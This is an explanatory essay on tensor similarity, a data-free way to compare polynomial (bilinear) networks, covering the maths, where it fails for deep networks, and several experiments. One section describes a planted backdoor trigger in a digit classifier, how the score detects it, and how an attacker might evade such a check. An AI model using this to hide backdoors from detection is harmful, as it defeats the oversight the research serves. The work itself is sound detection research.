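ReLU networks are hard to compare over all inputs because their functions consist of so many linear pieces. A network that computes a polynomial avoids this problem because one formula holds for every input. Two polynomials are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients are equal, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues based tensor similarity on this fact.

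Comparing the products W₂W₁ was enough to tell whether two-layer linear networks compute the same function. The counterpart of this product for a polynomial network is called its weight tensor. A tensor is a table of numbers, like a matrix, but it can have more indices than just row and column.

### Bilinear layers and bilinear attention

The basic building block is the bilinear layer, which computes

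D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, and D takes weighted sums of the products. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) describes this layer as a gated linear unit without the nonlinearity. Many current language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which passes one of the two sums through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying.

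If we multiply everything out, the layer's output number k is

Σᵢⱼ T_kij xᵢxⱼ, where T_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj

The layer's weight tensor T has one index for the output and two for the inputs, and it gives the coefficients of a quadratic polynomial for each output. T is a sum over the hidden units h, so reordering them doesn't change T. Neither does multiplying a unit's weights in L by some number and dividing its weights in R by the same number.

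A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x. Appending a constant 1 to the input allows for biases, because products with the 1 supply the linear terms and the constant term.

Each layer doubles the maximum degree, so L layers with a constant input can express polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*). Three layers give degree 8, so the weight tensor of the whole network has eight input indices. With 100 inputs, it would have 10¹⁶ entries for each output. Nobody writes this tensor out, because the layers' much smaller matrices already determine it.

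Transformers also need a polynomial form of attention. Ordinary attention passes its scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1 and is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention instead computes two query–key scores for each pair of tokens and uses their product as the weight. The output at position s is

Σ_t (q_s · k_t)(q′_s · k′_t) W_O W_V x_t

where t runs over the tokens that position s can draw on. The queries, keys and values are all linear in the activations, so the output has degree 5. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* points out that this form needs twice as many query and key matrices as ordinary attention and is less expressive.

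The change of architecture that tensor similarity requires seems to reduce performance only slightly in small models. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier language-modelling results in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. In their own tests, bilinear layers reached the same loss as the alternative when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers to read house numbers in photographs. The bilinear networks were 84% to 87% accurate, 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth.

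### The score and the need to symmetrise

If T and T′ are the weight tensors of two networks, their tensor similarity is

S(T, T′) = ⟨T, T′⟩ / √(⟨T, T⟩ · ⟨T′, T′⟩)

where ⟨·, ·⟩ is an inner product. The simplest inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which makes S the ordinary cosine between two long lists of coefficients. This version fails on a very small example.

Suppose one layer has a single hidden unit that computes x₁ times x₂, and another has one that computes x₂ times x₁, which is the same function. For the first layer, L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), so the only nonzero entry of T is a 1 in row 1, column 2. For the second layer, L and R are swapped, so the 1 is in row 2, column 1. No position is nonzero in both tables, so their inner product is 0.

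The polynomial depends only on the sum of the two entries, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same term. Symmetrising replaces each entry with the average of that entry and the one mirrored across the diagonal. The two tables then each have ½ in both positions, so their similarity is 1.

Any square table is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Symmetrising removes the antisymmetric part. Pearce and colleagues show that this never changes the function, because the antisymmetric terms cancel in pairs for every x.

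Leaving the antisymmetric part in can also make different functions look alike. Suppose one layer computes x₁² and another computes x₂², and we add 10x₁x₂ − 10x₂x₁ to both. The added term is zero for every input, but it dominates both tables, so the raw cosine is 200/201, or about 0.995. After symmetrising, the cosine is 0.

In practice, one can symmetrise a layer without forming T. *Bilinear*, the documentation of a software library for these layers, uses the identity

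(l + r)² − (l − r)² = 4lr

to replace each hidden unit by two units that square a single weighted sum. This doubles the number of hidden units. The identity also provides a good test for a similarity measure, because x₁x₂ can come from one unit that multiplies or from two that square. A method that matches units one-to-one would leave one of the two squaring units without a partner. The symmetrised tensors are identical, so the tensor similarity is 1.

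### Why a score of 1 means the same function

For networks with a single bilinear layer, the symmetrised score is provably 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

The first step shows that the function determines the symmetrised tensor. Let q be a quadratic function with no linear or constant terms, and let eᵢ be the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then the entries of its symmetric table are

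T_ij = ½ [q(eᵢ + eⱼ) − q(eᵢ) − q(eⱼ)]

For q = x₁x₂, the entry in row 1, column 2 is ½(1 − 0 − 0) = ½, as before. This is an example of polarisation, which recovers a symmetric tensor from the polynomial it represents. Similar formulas exist for every degree. The constant input extends the result to polynomials with lower-degree terms, because multiplying such a term by 1s raises it to the full degree without merging it with any other term.

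The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which ⟨T, T′⟩ is at most the product of the tensors' lengths. It equals that product only when T′ = cT for some positive number c. A score of 1 therefore means that the tensors are positive multiples of each other, and by the first step so are the functions. If c is negative, the score is −1.

The score therefore detects sign changes that do not appear in hidden activations. For the linear networks A, B and C discussed earlier, the weight tensor is the matrix W₂W₁, so A scores 1 against B and −1 against C, although A and C have identical hidden activations.

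Two classifiers can assign the same probabilities to every input and still have a low tensor similarity. The weight tensor describes the logits, the outputs before the final softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the tensor but not the probabilities. For example, one classifier might have the logits x₁x₂ and 0, and another might have 0 and −x₁x₂. Their probabilities are identical, but their tensor similarity is 0 because each logit is zero in one of the networks. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before the comparison would fix this, raising the similarity in the example to 1.

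A score slightly below 1 gives no comparable guarantee. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ have a similarity of about 0.995, but at the input (1, 1, 10, 10), the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 11. The gap grows without limit as x₃ and x₄ increase. The path-metric for ReLU networks, by contrast, limits the difference in outputs at any given input. Dooms and colleagues' compression method can keep the length of the tensor difference T − T′ below a chosen fraction ε of the length of T. With ε = 0.1, the similarity is at least √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. They leave it to future work to turn this bound into a limit on the loss.

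### The Gaussian metric

The symmetrised cosine treats every pair of different monomials as unrelated. So x₁² and x₂² score 0, although both are always positive and they often have similar values. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore also define a second inner product, the Gaussian metric, which corresponds directly to behaviour. It is the average, over random inputs x, of the inner product between the two networks' outputs:

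⟨T, T′⟩_Gauss = E[f(x) · f′(x)]

where the coordinates of x are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

No one has to draw any inputs to compute this average. For quadratic functions, the product f(x) · f′(x) contains terms with four coordinates, such as xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. A result called Isserlis' theorem gives the average of each by counting the ways to divide the four factors into two pairs with matching coordinates. There are three ways to divide them:

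- i with j and k with l, which pairs factors within the same network
- i with k and j with l, which pairs factors across the networks
- i with l and j with k, which also pairs factors across the networks

Adding up all the terms for a single output gives

E[f(x) f′(x)] = 2⟨T, T′⟩ + tr(T) · tr(T′)

for symmetric T and T′, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With several outputs, one adds up the results.

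The tables for x₁² and x₂² each have a single 1, in different places on the diagonal. Their ordinary inner product is 0 and each trace is 1, so the average is 0 + 1 = 1. Comparing either function with itself gives 2 + 1 = 3. The similarity is therefore 1/√(3 · 3) = 1/3. The definition gives the same result, since the average of x₁²x₂² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3.

For polynomials of degree n, the formula becomes a sum over m, the number of pairs that lie within each network:

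Σₘ c(n, m) ⟨τᵐT, τᵐT′⟩, where c(n, m) = [n! / (2ᵐ m! (n − 2m)!)]² · (n − 2m)!

The operation τ sets two input indices equal and sums over them, as the trace does for a matrix, and τᵐ does this m times. For x₁⁴ compared with itself, the three terms are 24, 72 and 9, which add up to 105, the average of x₁⁸.

The table compares the scores for some pairs of functions.

| Functions | Raw tensors | Symmetrised | Gaussian metric |
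|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ and x₂ · x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x₁² and x₁² + x₂² | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² and x₁₀₁² + … + x₂₀₀² | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The last two functions have no inputs in common, but on Gaussian inputs both nearly always output something close to 100, so the Gaussian metric correctly rates their outputs as similar. The metric doesn't subtract the average output, whereas CKA subtracts the average activation. If it did, the similarity would be 0, and so would the score of 1/3 for x₁² and x₂². The symmetrised score is better for finding out whether two networks use the same inputs, and the Gaussian score for finding out how close their outputs are.

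For a single layer, both metrics give a score of 1 to exactly the same pairs, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' description of the Gaussian metric as the stricter one is misleading. If the average of f(x)² is zero, the polynomial f must be zero everywhere, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument works for the Gaussian metric too. The two scores differ only for networks whose functions are not multiples of each other.

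The formula needs a small correction for networks with biases, because its derivation treats every input coordinate as random, but the coordinate added to represent the biases is always 1. For example, the constant function 1 and the function x₁² have a Gaussian similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, but the uncorrected formula gives 1/3.

The Gaussian metric also shows how a data-free score weights the inputs, since it compares behaviour on random noise. For an image classifier, a typical Gaussian input looks like static. If x₂ is zero in all real data, then x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² agree on every real input, but both versions of the score give them a similarity of 0. Someone looking for a backdoor needs this sensitivity, but when choosing between two models for everyday use, the score may mostly reflect differences that will never matter.

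One can replace the Gaussian distribution with any other. The inner product then depends on the averages of all products of 2n coordinates under the new distribution. Estimating these averages from real data would make the score depend on that data again, and there are very many of them when n is large.

### The Gram recursion

For one layer, we could write out the tensors and compare them entry by entry. The tensors for deep networks are far too large to write out, but we can still compute their inner product one layer at a time.

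The method relies on the fact that the inner product of two tensor products uv and u′v′ is ⟨u, u′⟩ · ⟨v, v′⟩, provided we keep the factors in order. A hidden unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two quantities from the layer below. To compare two such units, we therefore need only the inner products between the quantities they multiply, which we can collect in a table called a Gram matrix.

Let G be the Gram matrix for the layer below, with one row for each of the first network's values and one column for each of the second's. At the input, both networks have the same coordinates, so G starts as the identity matrix. For each layer, with primes marking the second network's weights, the recursion has three steps:

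1. Compute the four matrices LGL′ᵀ, RGR′ᵀ, LGR′ᵀ and RGL′ᵀ.
2. Multiply the first two element by element, multiply the last two element by element, and add the results to get a matrix E.
3. Replace G by DED′ᵀ and go on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the inner product of the two networks. Running the recursion on each network paired with itself gives the two lengths needed for the score.

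The last two matrices in step 1 are for symmetrising. In the example with x₁ times x₂ and x₂ times x₁, the first two matrices are both 0 and the last two are both 1, so E = 0 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1. Comparing either layer with itself also gives 1, so the similarity is 1. Two terms are enough because symmetrising one network in each pair has the same effect as symmetrising both. Averaging the terms would mean dividing E by 2. If the networks have the same depth, skipping this division multiplies all three inner products by the same number, so the score doesn't change.

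If every layer has width h, the matrix multiplications take time proportional to h³ per layer, or Lh³ in total. For layers of 1,000 units, one pass takes about eight billion multiplications per layer, a small job for a modern computer. The number of steps grows linearly with the number of layers, although each new layer squares the size of the full tensor. Dooms and colleagues used related Gram matrices to rank the directions within each hidden layer of a single network, which takes time proportional to Lh⁴. In a three-layer classifier, they could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

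The two networks' hidden layers can have different widths, and we don't have to match their units. If we multiply one layer's D by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's L and R, the changes cancel in the recursion. The similarity is therefore unaffected by this freedom between layers, which made it difficult to compare weights directly.

The same calculation can compare two networks on a single output, such as the logit for the digit 9, using only the slice of each tensor that holds that output's coefficients. It can also compare a network with the difference between two others, since ⟨T, T′ − T″⟩ = ⟨T, T′⟩ − ⟨T, T″⟩. If T″ and T′ are a network's tensors before and after further training, this measures how much a third network resembles the change.

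### Where the guarantee fails for deep networks

The recursion symmetrises each layer separately. A calculation with the published equations shows that this is enough for a single bilinear layer but not for two.

Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in its second. Another computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. Both networks compute x₁²x₂² for every input, so their similarity should be 1.

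In the first layer, we compare the unit x₁x₂, which has L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), with the unit x₁², which has L′ = R′ = (1, 0). The four matrices in step 1 are single numbers: LL′ᵀ = 1, RR′ᵀ = 0, LR′ᵀ = 1 and RL′ᵀ = 0. So E = 1 · 0 + 1 · 0 = 0. Comparing x₁x₂ with x₂² also gives 0. The Gram matrix after the first layer therefore contains only zeros, and the second layer cannot produce a nonzero similarity from it. The recursion gives the two networks a similarity of 0, even though they compute the same function.

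The full tensor shows what went wrong. It has four input indices, and the term x₁²x₂² can appear in any entry where two indices are 1 and two are 2. There are six such entries:

- 1212, 1221, 2112 and 2121, which the first network uses, because each of its first-layer products contains one x₁ and one x₂
- 1122 and 2211, which the second network uses, because its first-layer products are x₁x₁ and x₂x₂

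Symmetrising within layers can swap the indices in the first pair, swap those in the second pair, or exchange the two pairs. None of these operations turns 1212 into 1122. Symmetrising the full tensor would spread both networks' coefficients evenly over all six entries and give a similarity of 1. The recursion covers 8 of the 24 ways to reorder the indices for two layers, and 128 of 40,320 for three.

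A simpler function can cause the same failure if the networks have biases. One network could compute x₁x₂ in its first layer and multiply it by 1 in its second. Another could multiply x₁ and x₂ each by 1 in its first layer and multiply them together in its second. The recursion again gives a similarity of 0. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues required that a score not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one layer or several, but their recursion fails to meet that requirement in this example.

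They acknowledge that symmetrising within layers covers only some of the possible reorderings. But they also say that it removes all the freedom that comes from permuting the inputs, and that the resulting tensors correspond one-to-one with polynomials. The first example contradicts both claims for networks with more than one layer.

If the recursion gives a score of 1, the layerwise symmetrised tensors are positive multiples of each other, and so are the functions they represent, so a perfect score still proves equivalence, apart from rounding errors. A low score no longer proves that the functions differ, because the networks may build the same function in different ways. This problem is likely to be worse for networks trained separately, since networks that share most of their training probably divide the computation between their layers in similar ways.

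Symmetrising the full tensor would restore the guarantee, but no fast method is known for doing this in general. Suppose one network multiplies together n weighted sums of its n inputs, and another computes x₁x₂ ⋯ xₙ. Bilinear layers can compute either product with a depth of only log₂ n. The inner product of the two fully symmetrised tensors is then the permanent of the first network's n-by-n table of weights, divided by n!. The permanent is given by the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants are easy to compute, but the best known exact methods for permanents take about twice as long for each additional row. So for deep networks, invariance conflicts with speed, at least with this kind of score.

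The true Gaussian average would also give a similarity of 1 in both examples, because it depends only on the outputs. But the formula with τ assumes that the tensor is symmetric in all its inputs, so that any pair of indices can be summed over with the same result. Symmetrising within layers does not ensure this symmetry. In their appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give explicit steps only for the layerwise version, and they describe the algorithms in their experiments as similar to this recursion. Their scores for a two-layer language model may therefore understate how alike some networks are.

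Running deep polynomial networks on random inputs is a quick way to settle doubtful cases, and it can detect equivalences that the recursion misses. Two different polynomials can agree only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so a single random Gaussian input will almost certainly reveal a difference if the computer's precision is high enough. To allow for a positive multiple, one can check whether the ratio between the two networks' outputs is the same for several random inputs. The test is less reliable for ReLU networks, because they can be exactly equal over a large region and differ elsewhere.

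## What tensor similarity has shown in experiments

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity in four experiments. Three used networks with a single bilinear layer, and the fourth used a two-layer language model. In each experiment, they saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and computed the similarity between every pair. In the resulting table, a block of high values marks a period when the network's function hardly changed, and the edge of a block marks a sudden change.

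### Forgetting a digit

The first task was to recognise single digits in SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used about 73,000 greyscale images for training and 26,000 for validation. The network, which has no biases, maps an image linearly to 128 numbers, passes them through a bilinear layer with 256 hidden units, and maps the result linearly to ten outputs.

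Training began with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit at a time until the training data included all ten. Three more stages followed. The first was a control that continued training on all ten digits. The second left out the nines, and the third brought them back. The learning rate restarted at each stage, so the control shows how much a restart and extra training change the network by themselves.

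The network forgot how to recognise nines when they were removed from the training data. Tensor similarity separated the stages with nines from the stages without them. The separation was clearer in the slice for the digit 9, which holds only that output's coefficients. In that slice, checkpoints from before nines were added were similar to those from after their removal, and both had a similarity near zero with checkpoints from the stages that included nines. The control stage grouped with the other stages that included nines, so the restart did not cause a comparable change. CKA on the outputs and the cosine between the weights showed much weaker patterns.

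The slice probably returned to its earlier state because a classifier trained without nines learns to keep its output for nines low on every image, and it learns this again when the nines are removed. Measuring accuracy on a few pictures of nines would also have detected the forgetting, so the experiment mainly checks that the score detects a known change and attributes it to the right output.

In a second, more demanding version of the test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained another network of the same design from a different random seed and on a different subset of SVHN, first with the digits 0 to 8 and then with all ten. Subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one isolates the change from learning nines. They compared this difference with the first network throughout the first network's training. The similarity fell when they removed the nines and recovered when they brought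 them back.

This comparison was across separate training runs and didn't require matching their hidden units, which don't correspond. Earlier work by Pearce and colleagues suggests why it can succeed. They trained single-layer bilinear networks on MNIST several times and compared the main direction in each digit's symmetrised table of coefficients. The cosine between runs was 0.8 to 0.9, depending on network size.

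### Modular addition

In the second experiment, the network received two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Each number was given as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 marking its value. The network was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Small networks often learn this task in two steps. They first memorise the training pairs and only later, sometimes quite suddenly, begin to answer the other pairs correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The general solution represents the numbers as angles and uses identities such as

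cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) · cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) · sin(ωb)

for a few frequencies ω. The right-hand side consists of products, which a bilinear layer can compute directly.

The table of tensor similarities had three blocks: the random starting network, the memorising network and the final solution. It also showed that the function kept changing after validation accuracy reached 100%, as the network adjusted its frequencies, which settled only near the end of training.

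The loss also kept falling until about then, so accuracy was the only misleading signal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report no other similarity measure for this experiment. Comparing outputs on all 12,769 pairs would have covered every valid input, so a data-free score doesn't improve coverage here. The score did show the stages of training without anyone needing to work out the algorithm first.

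### A planted backdoor

The third experiment is the most relevant to safety, and it uses the same kind of network as the first. During an injection phase, 10% of the training images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner, all labeled 9. The network learned to label 96% of images with the diamond as 9. On clean images it was still 85% accurate in training and 81% in testing, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

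To summarise each table of similarities, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues split the checkpoints into those before and those after the injection. Their contrast score Δ is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. For example, if the average similarity were 0.9 within the groups and 0.6 between them, Δ would be 0.3.

| What they compared | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
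| Weights, by cosine | 0.15 |
| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, slice for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gives the strongest contrast, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity does best among the methods that don't. The cosine between weights does nearly as well, probably because all the checkpoints come from one run and the hidden units stay in place. Each result is a single value, with no measure of spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the gap between 0.15 and 0.24 is.

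The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a backdoor from that of harmless further training, because it had no control network trained from the same starting point for equally long on clean images only. The control stage of the forgetting experiment partly makes up for this, since it used the same network and mostly the same settings, and continued training on clean data changed little. But the forgetting experiment also showed that legitimate changes to the training data can drastically alter the slice for the digit 9. A high Δ for that slice means that the network now treats nines differently, which could be because it learned a backdoor or because it was trained on better pictures of nines.

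The experimenters also knew the target class in advance, because they had chosen it. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them conceded that picking out the slice for 9 would be cheating in a real investigation, and suggested computing which outputs had changed most. That would mostly point to 9, though the digit 4 was affected too. Inspecting every slice is easy with ten outputs, but a language model has thousands of possible output tokens, and a backdoor might make it write harmful code instead of one particular token.

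An investigator would also need a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. In addition, this backdoor was not designed to evade the score. An attacker could penalize changes to the weight tensor during training, and the experiment doesn't show how well the backdoor would survive that penalty.

The experiment left out a simple alternative, which is to compare the networks' outputs on images of random noise. The Gaussian score is an average over such noise, so running these single-layer networks on enough of these images would give nearly the same result. Comparing outputs could still find this backdoor, even though clean photographs were a poor choice of inputs. The closed formula avoids sampling error, which matters more for deeper networks.

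### From detecting a change to explaining it

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show detection of a change more thoroughly than attribution, which means identifying the components that cause it. For example, a reader can't tell from a contrast of 0.43 for the digit 9 that the cause is a black diamond, or where in the image the diamond is.

Existing methods could probably reveal more about networks this small. The slice for one digit is a symmetric table with an entry for every pair of pixels, and its eigenvectors can be displayed as images. Pearce and colleagues used them to find that a network trained on MNIST without regularisation had become sensitive to pixels near the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the examples. Without running the network on any images, they used these patterns to build masks that made it misread digits. Applying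 the same analysis to the difference between the slices before and after the injection might show the diamond itself.

Eigenvectors are much harder to interpret in deeper networks, because the inputs to a middle layer are not pixels. Pearce and colleagues interpreted them using features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned from activations on a dataset. The interpretation therefore depends on data, even if the similarity score does not.

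### A small language model

The fourth experiment used a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. It had 2,885,632 parameters, almost three quarters of them in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it for five hours on one graphics processor, using about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They saved 101 checkpoints, closely spaced at first and further apart later.

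One experiment compared tensor similarity with four other measures: the cosine between the weights, and the similarity of the outputs on text, the outputs on Gaussian noise, and the activations just before the output step. In the reported results, existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, whereas tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions. As a rough independent sign of change, the experiment also tracked how the network's predictions of common short token sequences compared with its predictions on held-out text. This score kept changing through most of training.

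That agreement is encouraging but loose, because a score that keeps changing doesn't confirm that the network reorganised itself at the particular moments when tensor similarity dropped. Nobody has yet identified what the network learned at each transition. The recursion can also miss equivalences between networks with more than one layer, so some of the transitions might be changes more in how the network computes its answers than in the answers themselves.

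If tensor similarity were computed as an exact Gaussian average, it should match the similarity of outputs on Gaussian noise of the same scale, apart from sampling error. So if the outputs on noise made the later checkpoints hard to tell apart, there must be another reason why tensor similarity distinguished them more clearly. Symmetrising layer by layer may be responsible, because it departs from the true average. The scale of the noise may also matter, because larger inputs give more weight to high-degree terms, and two layers of bilinear attention can produce terms of degree 25. At such high degrees, a few unusually large inputs could also dominate the sampled average.

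### Inputs that are not Gaussian

In an appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of outputs on other kinds of input. They trained single-layer bilinear networks to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers drawn from one of nine distributions, including uniform, two-peaked and correlated ones. For each distribution they used five random seeds and 14 checkpoints per run, and compared the networks in pairs.

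The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. The exception, with a correlation of 0.61, was a distribution in which the first three numbers were Gaussian and the last was always −10. The last number was practically never the second-highest, so the network learned never to choose that position. According to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, many of the weights therefore have no influence on the result but still count towards tensor similarity. The difference in scale may also matter, because the square of the last number is 100 on every input from this distribution but averages 1 on the Gaussian inputs on which tensor similarity is based.

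The eight high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the networks had not learned the task on six of those distributions. Reversing the signs of four numbers swaps the positions of the second-highest and third-highest, but doesn't change the output of a bilinear layer without biases. Such a network can therefore do little better than guess between the two positions when the data is symmetric around zero. Accuracy was about 50% on five of the six distributions and 39% on the other. Only three distributions produced networks with over 90% accuracy, and one of them was the exception to the high correlations.

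The task also has only four inputs, so each output is a quadratic function with ten coefficients, most of which matter on most inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the score is a good proxy on the condition that all the weights contribute meaningfully to the output. Photographs and text vary far less than noise of the same size, so real networks may often fail to meet this condition. In the backdoor experiment, for example, comparing outputs on clean images gave quite different contrasts from comparing weight tensors.

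### Behaviour on meaningless inputs

When the paper appeared online, a reader raised the related objection that the score does not weight behaviours by importance, so much of the measured difference between two language models could come from how they respond to random strings. Gaussian inputs are even further from language than random strings are, because a random vector generally does not represent any token.

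The modular addition task shows how large this share can be. Leaving biases aside, a quadratic function of its 226 inputs has 25,651 coefficients. Of these, 12,656 multiply two different entries from the same number's list. A valid input has only one 1 in each list, so these products are always zero. Just under half of the coefficients have no effect on any valid input, but tensor similarity still counts them.

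One of the paper's authors replied that sensitivity to random strings is an advantage for their purposes. They added that the definition allows other inner products, so one could use the covariance of a chosen dataset to give more weight to realistic inputs.

Using the data's covariance would make the score more useful for comparing everyday behaviour but less useful for finding hidden behaviour. A trigger that uses a direction in which ordinary data hardly varies would get almost no weight, so the backdoor would again be hard to see. The covariance also describes only pairs of coordinates, so noise with the same covariance as text would still lack text's more complex structure.

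### The performance of polynomial networks

Tensor similarity applies only to polynomial networks, and almost no deployed language model is one. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default. One can still stack such a layer's three weight matrices into a single tensor, but that tensor does not describe the layer's function as it would for a bilinear layer. How useful the score is therefore depends on whether people have a reason to build polynomial networks, and the evidence on their performance is fairly good for feed-forward layers.

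Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared feed-forward layers in a 12-layer encoder–decoder transformer, keeping parameter count and computation equal. The table gives the error (log-perplexity) in filling in missing text and, after further training, average scores on two sets of language tasks.

| Layer | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
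| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |

On the first measure, the bilinear layer closes about 70% of the gap between ReLU and SwiGLU. The task scores are noisier because each comes from a single run of further training.

Results of this kind don't always carry over to other settings. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested many proposed changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* and found that most did not meaningfully improve it, though SwiGLU was among the exceptions. They also observed that the changes that helped were often small or came from the codebase they were using. Shazeer, one of their co-authors, had also built on that codebase.

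Pearce and colleagues also found that bilinear layers performed only slightly worse than SwiGLU when trained on equal amounts of data. In six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU models needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear result.

Replacing softmax attention is the less certain step. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* compares four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of standard or bilinear feed-forward layers with softmax or bilinear attention. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Changing the feed-forward layers made almost no difference, so nearly all of the extra data was due to bilinear attention, even though it had about 10% more parameters. In smaller models the bilinear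 versions did much worse, possibly because the training code was tuned for softmax attention at that size. The paper's estimate for bilinear attention ranges from 15% worse than softmax to 10% better. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so even the fully bilinear model was not strictly the kind of network that tensor similarity requires.

The largest network in these tensor similarity experiments is more than a hundred times smaller than a half-billion-parameter model, which is itself small by current standards. No independent test of the score seems to have been published yet. One of the paper's authors has since recommended polynomial transformers mainly for research on models with fewer than a billion parameters, while admitting to not yet being able to interpret one the size of the smallest GPT-2.

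It may be possible to convert existing models instead of training new ones. Pearce and colleagues converted the feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers, although the survey describes training from scratch as necessary. The original layers use SwiGLU, which passes one of its two sums through z · sigmoid(βz), usually with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, and the layer becomes bilinear. They lowered β gradually to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training but no conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

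This makes it possible to compare individual feed-forward layers of two converted models, but comparing the whole models would also require converting their softmax attention. The extra training also changes the models, so it could weaken or remove a backdoor before anyone compares the weights.

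## Comparing models trained from a shared starting point

Many deployed language models share a starting point, which makes them easier to compare. Developers often take a trained network, the base model, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. The fine-tuned model starts with its units in the same order as the base model's, and a little extra training usually leaves that order unchanged. Researchers can then subtract one model's weights from the other's without matching the units first.

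Suppose fine-tuning changes the two-unit ReLU network with parameters (1, −1, 2, −1) to (1, −1, 2, −1.2). The difference is (0, 0, 0, −0.2), which is nonzero only for the weight that changed. If the two units also swapped places, the difference would be (−2, 2, −3.2, 3), even though swapping them doesn't change the function the fine-tuned network computes.

There is some direct evidence that units stay in place. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied many separately fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. Aligning the units within each attention head, using the methods of Git Re-Basin, required no reordering.

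Networks trained from the same random weights can still have a loss barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers, in which there was a barrier between networks trained from the same random weights but not between networks fine-tuned from the same trained model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) describes experiments in which a short period of joint training prevented a barrier. For networks that share only their initial weights, *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) finds that the presence of a barrier depends on the optimiser settings, the architecture and the dataset.

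### Copying layers from child to parent

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner fine-tuned copies of the ImageNet classifier N1 on distorted pictures. To see where the copy trained on all eight distortions had changed, they correlated its kernels with N1's in each convolutional layer. One layer in the middle of the network had changed the most.

They then copied that layer's weights from the child into N1 and changed nothing else. N1's accuracy improved on every one of the eight distortions, and its average rose by 2 percentage points to 55%. The layer contains 66,048 weights, about 0.25% of the network. Copying all the convolutional layers raised N1's accuracy to the child's, even though N1 kept its own final layer.

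Copying weights between models trained from a shared starting point works because the weights still connect to the units they were trained with, or to close equivalents. In a separately trained network, they would connect to unrelated units. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found that copying was effective between networks whose weights were already very similar.

The same layer changed the most in all of N1's children. The researchers took this as a sign that the layer encodes several low-level features, such as contrast and noise. But they did not train any of the children further on undistorted pictures alone, so the layer might change the most under any further training.

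### The weight difference

For a weight matrix W, the change from fine-tuning is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

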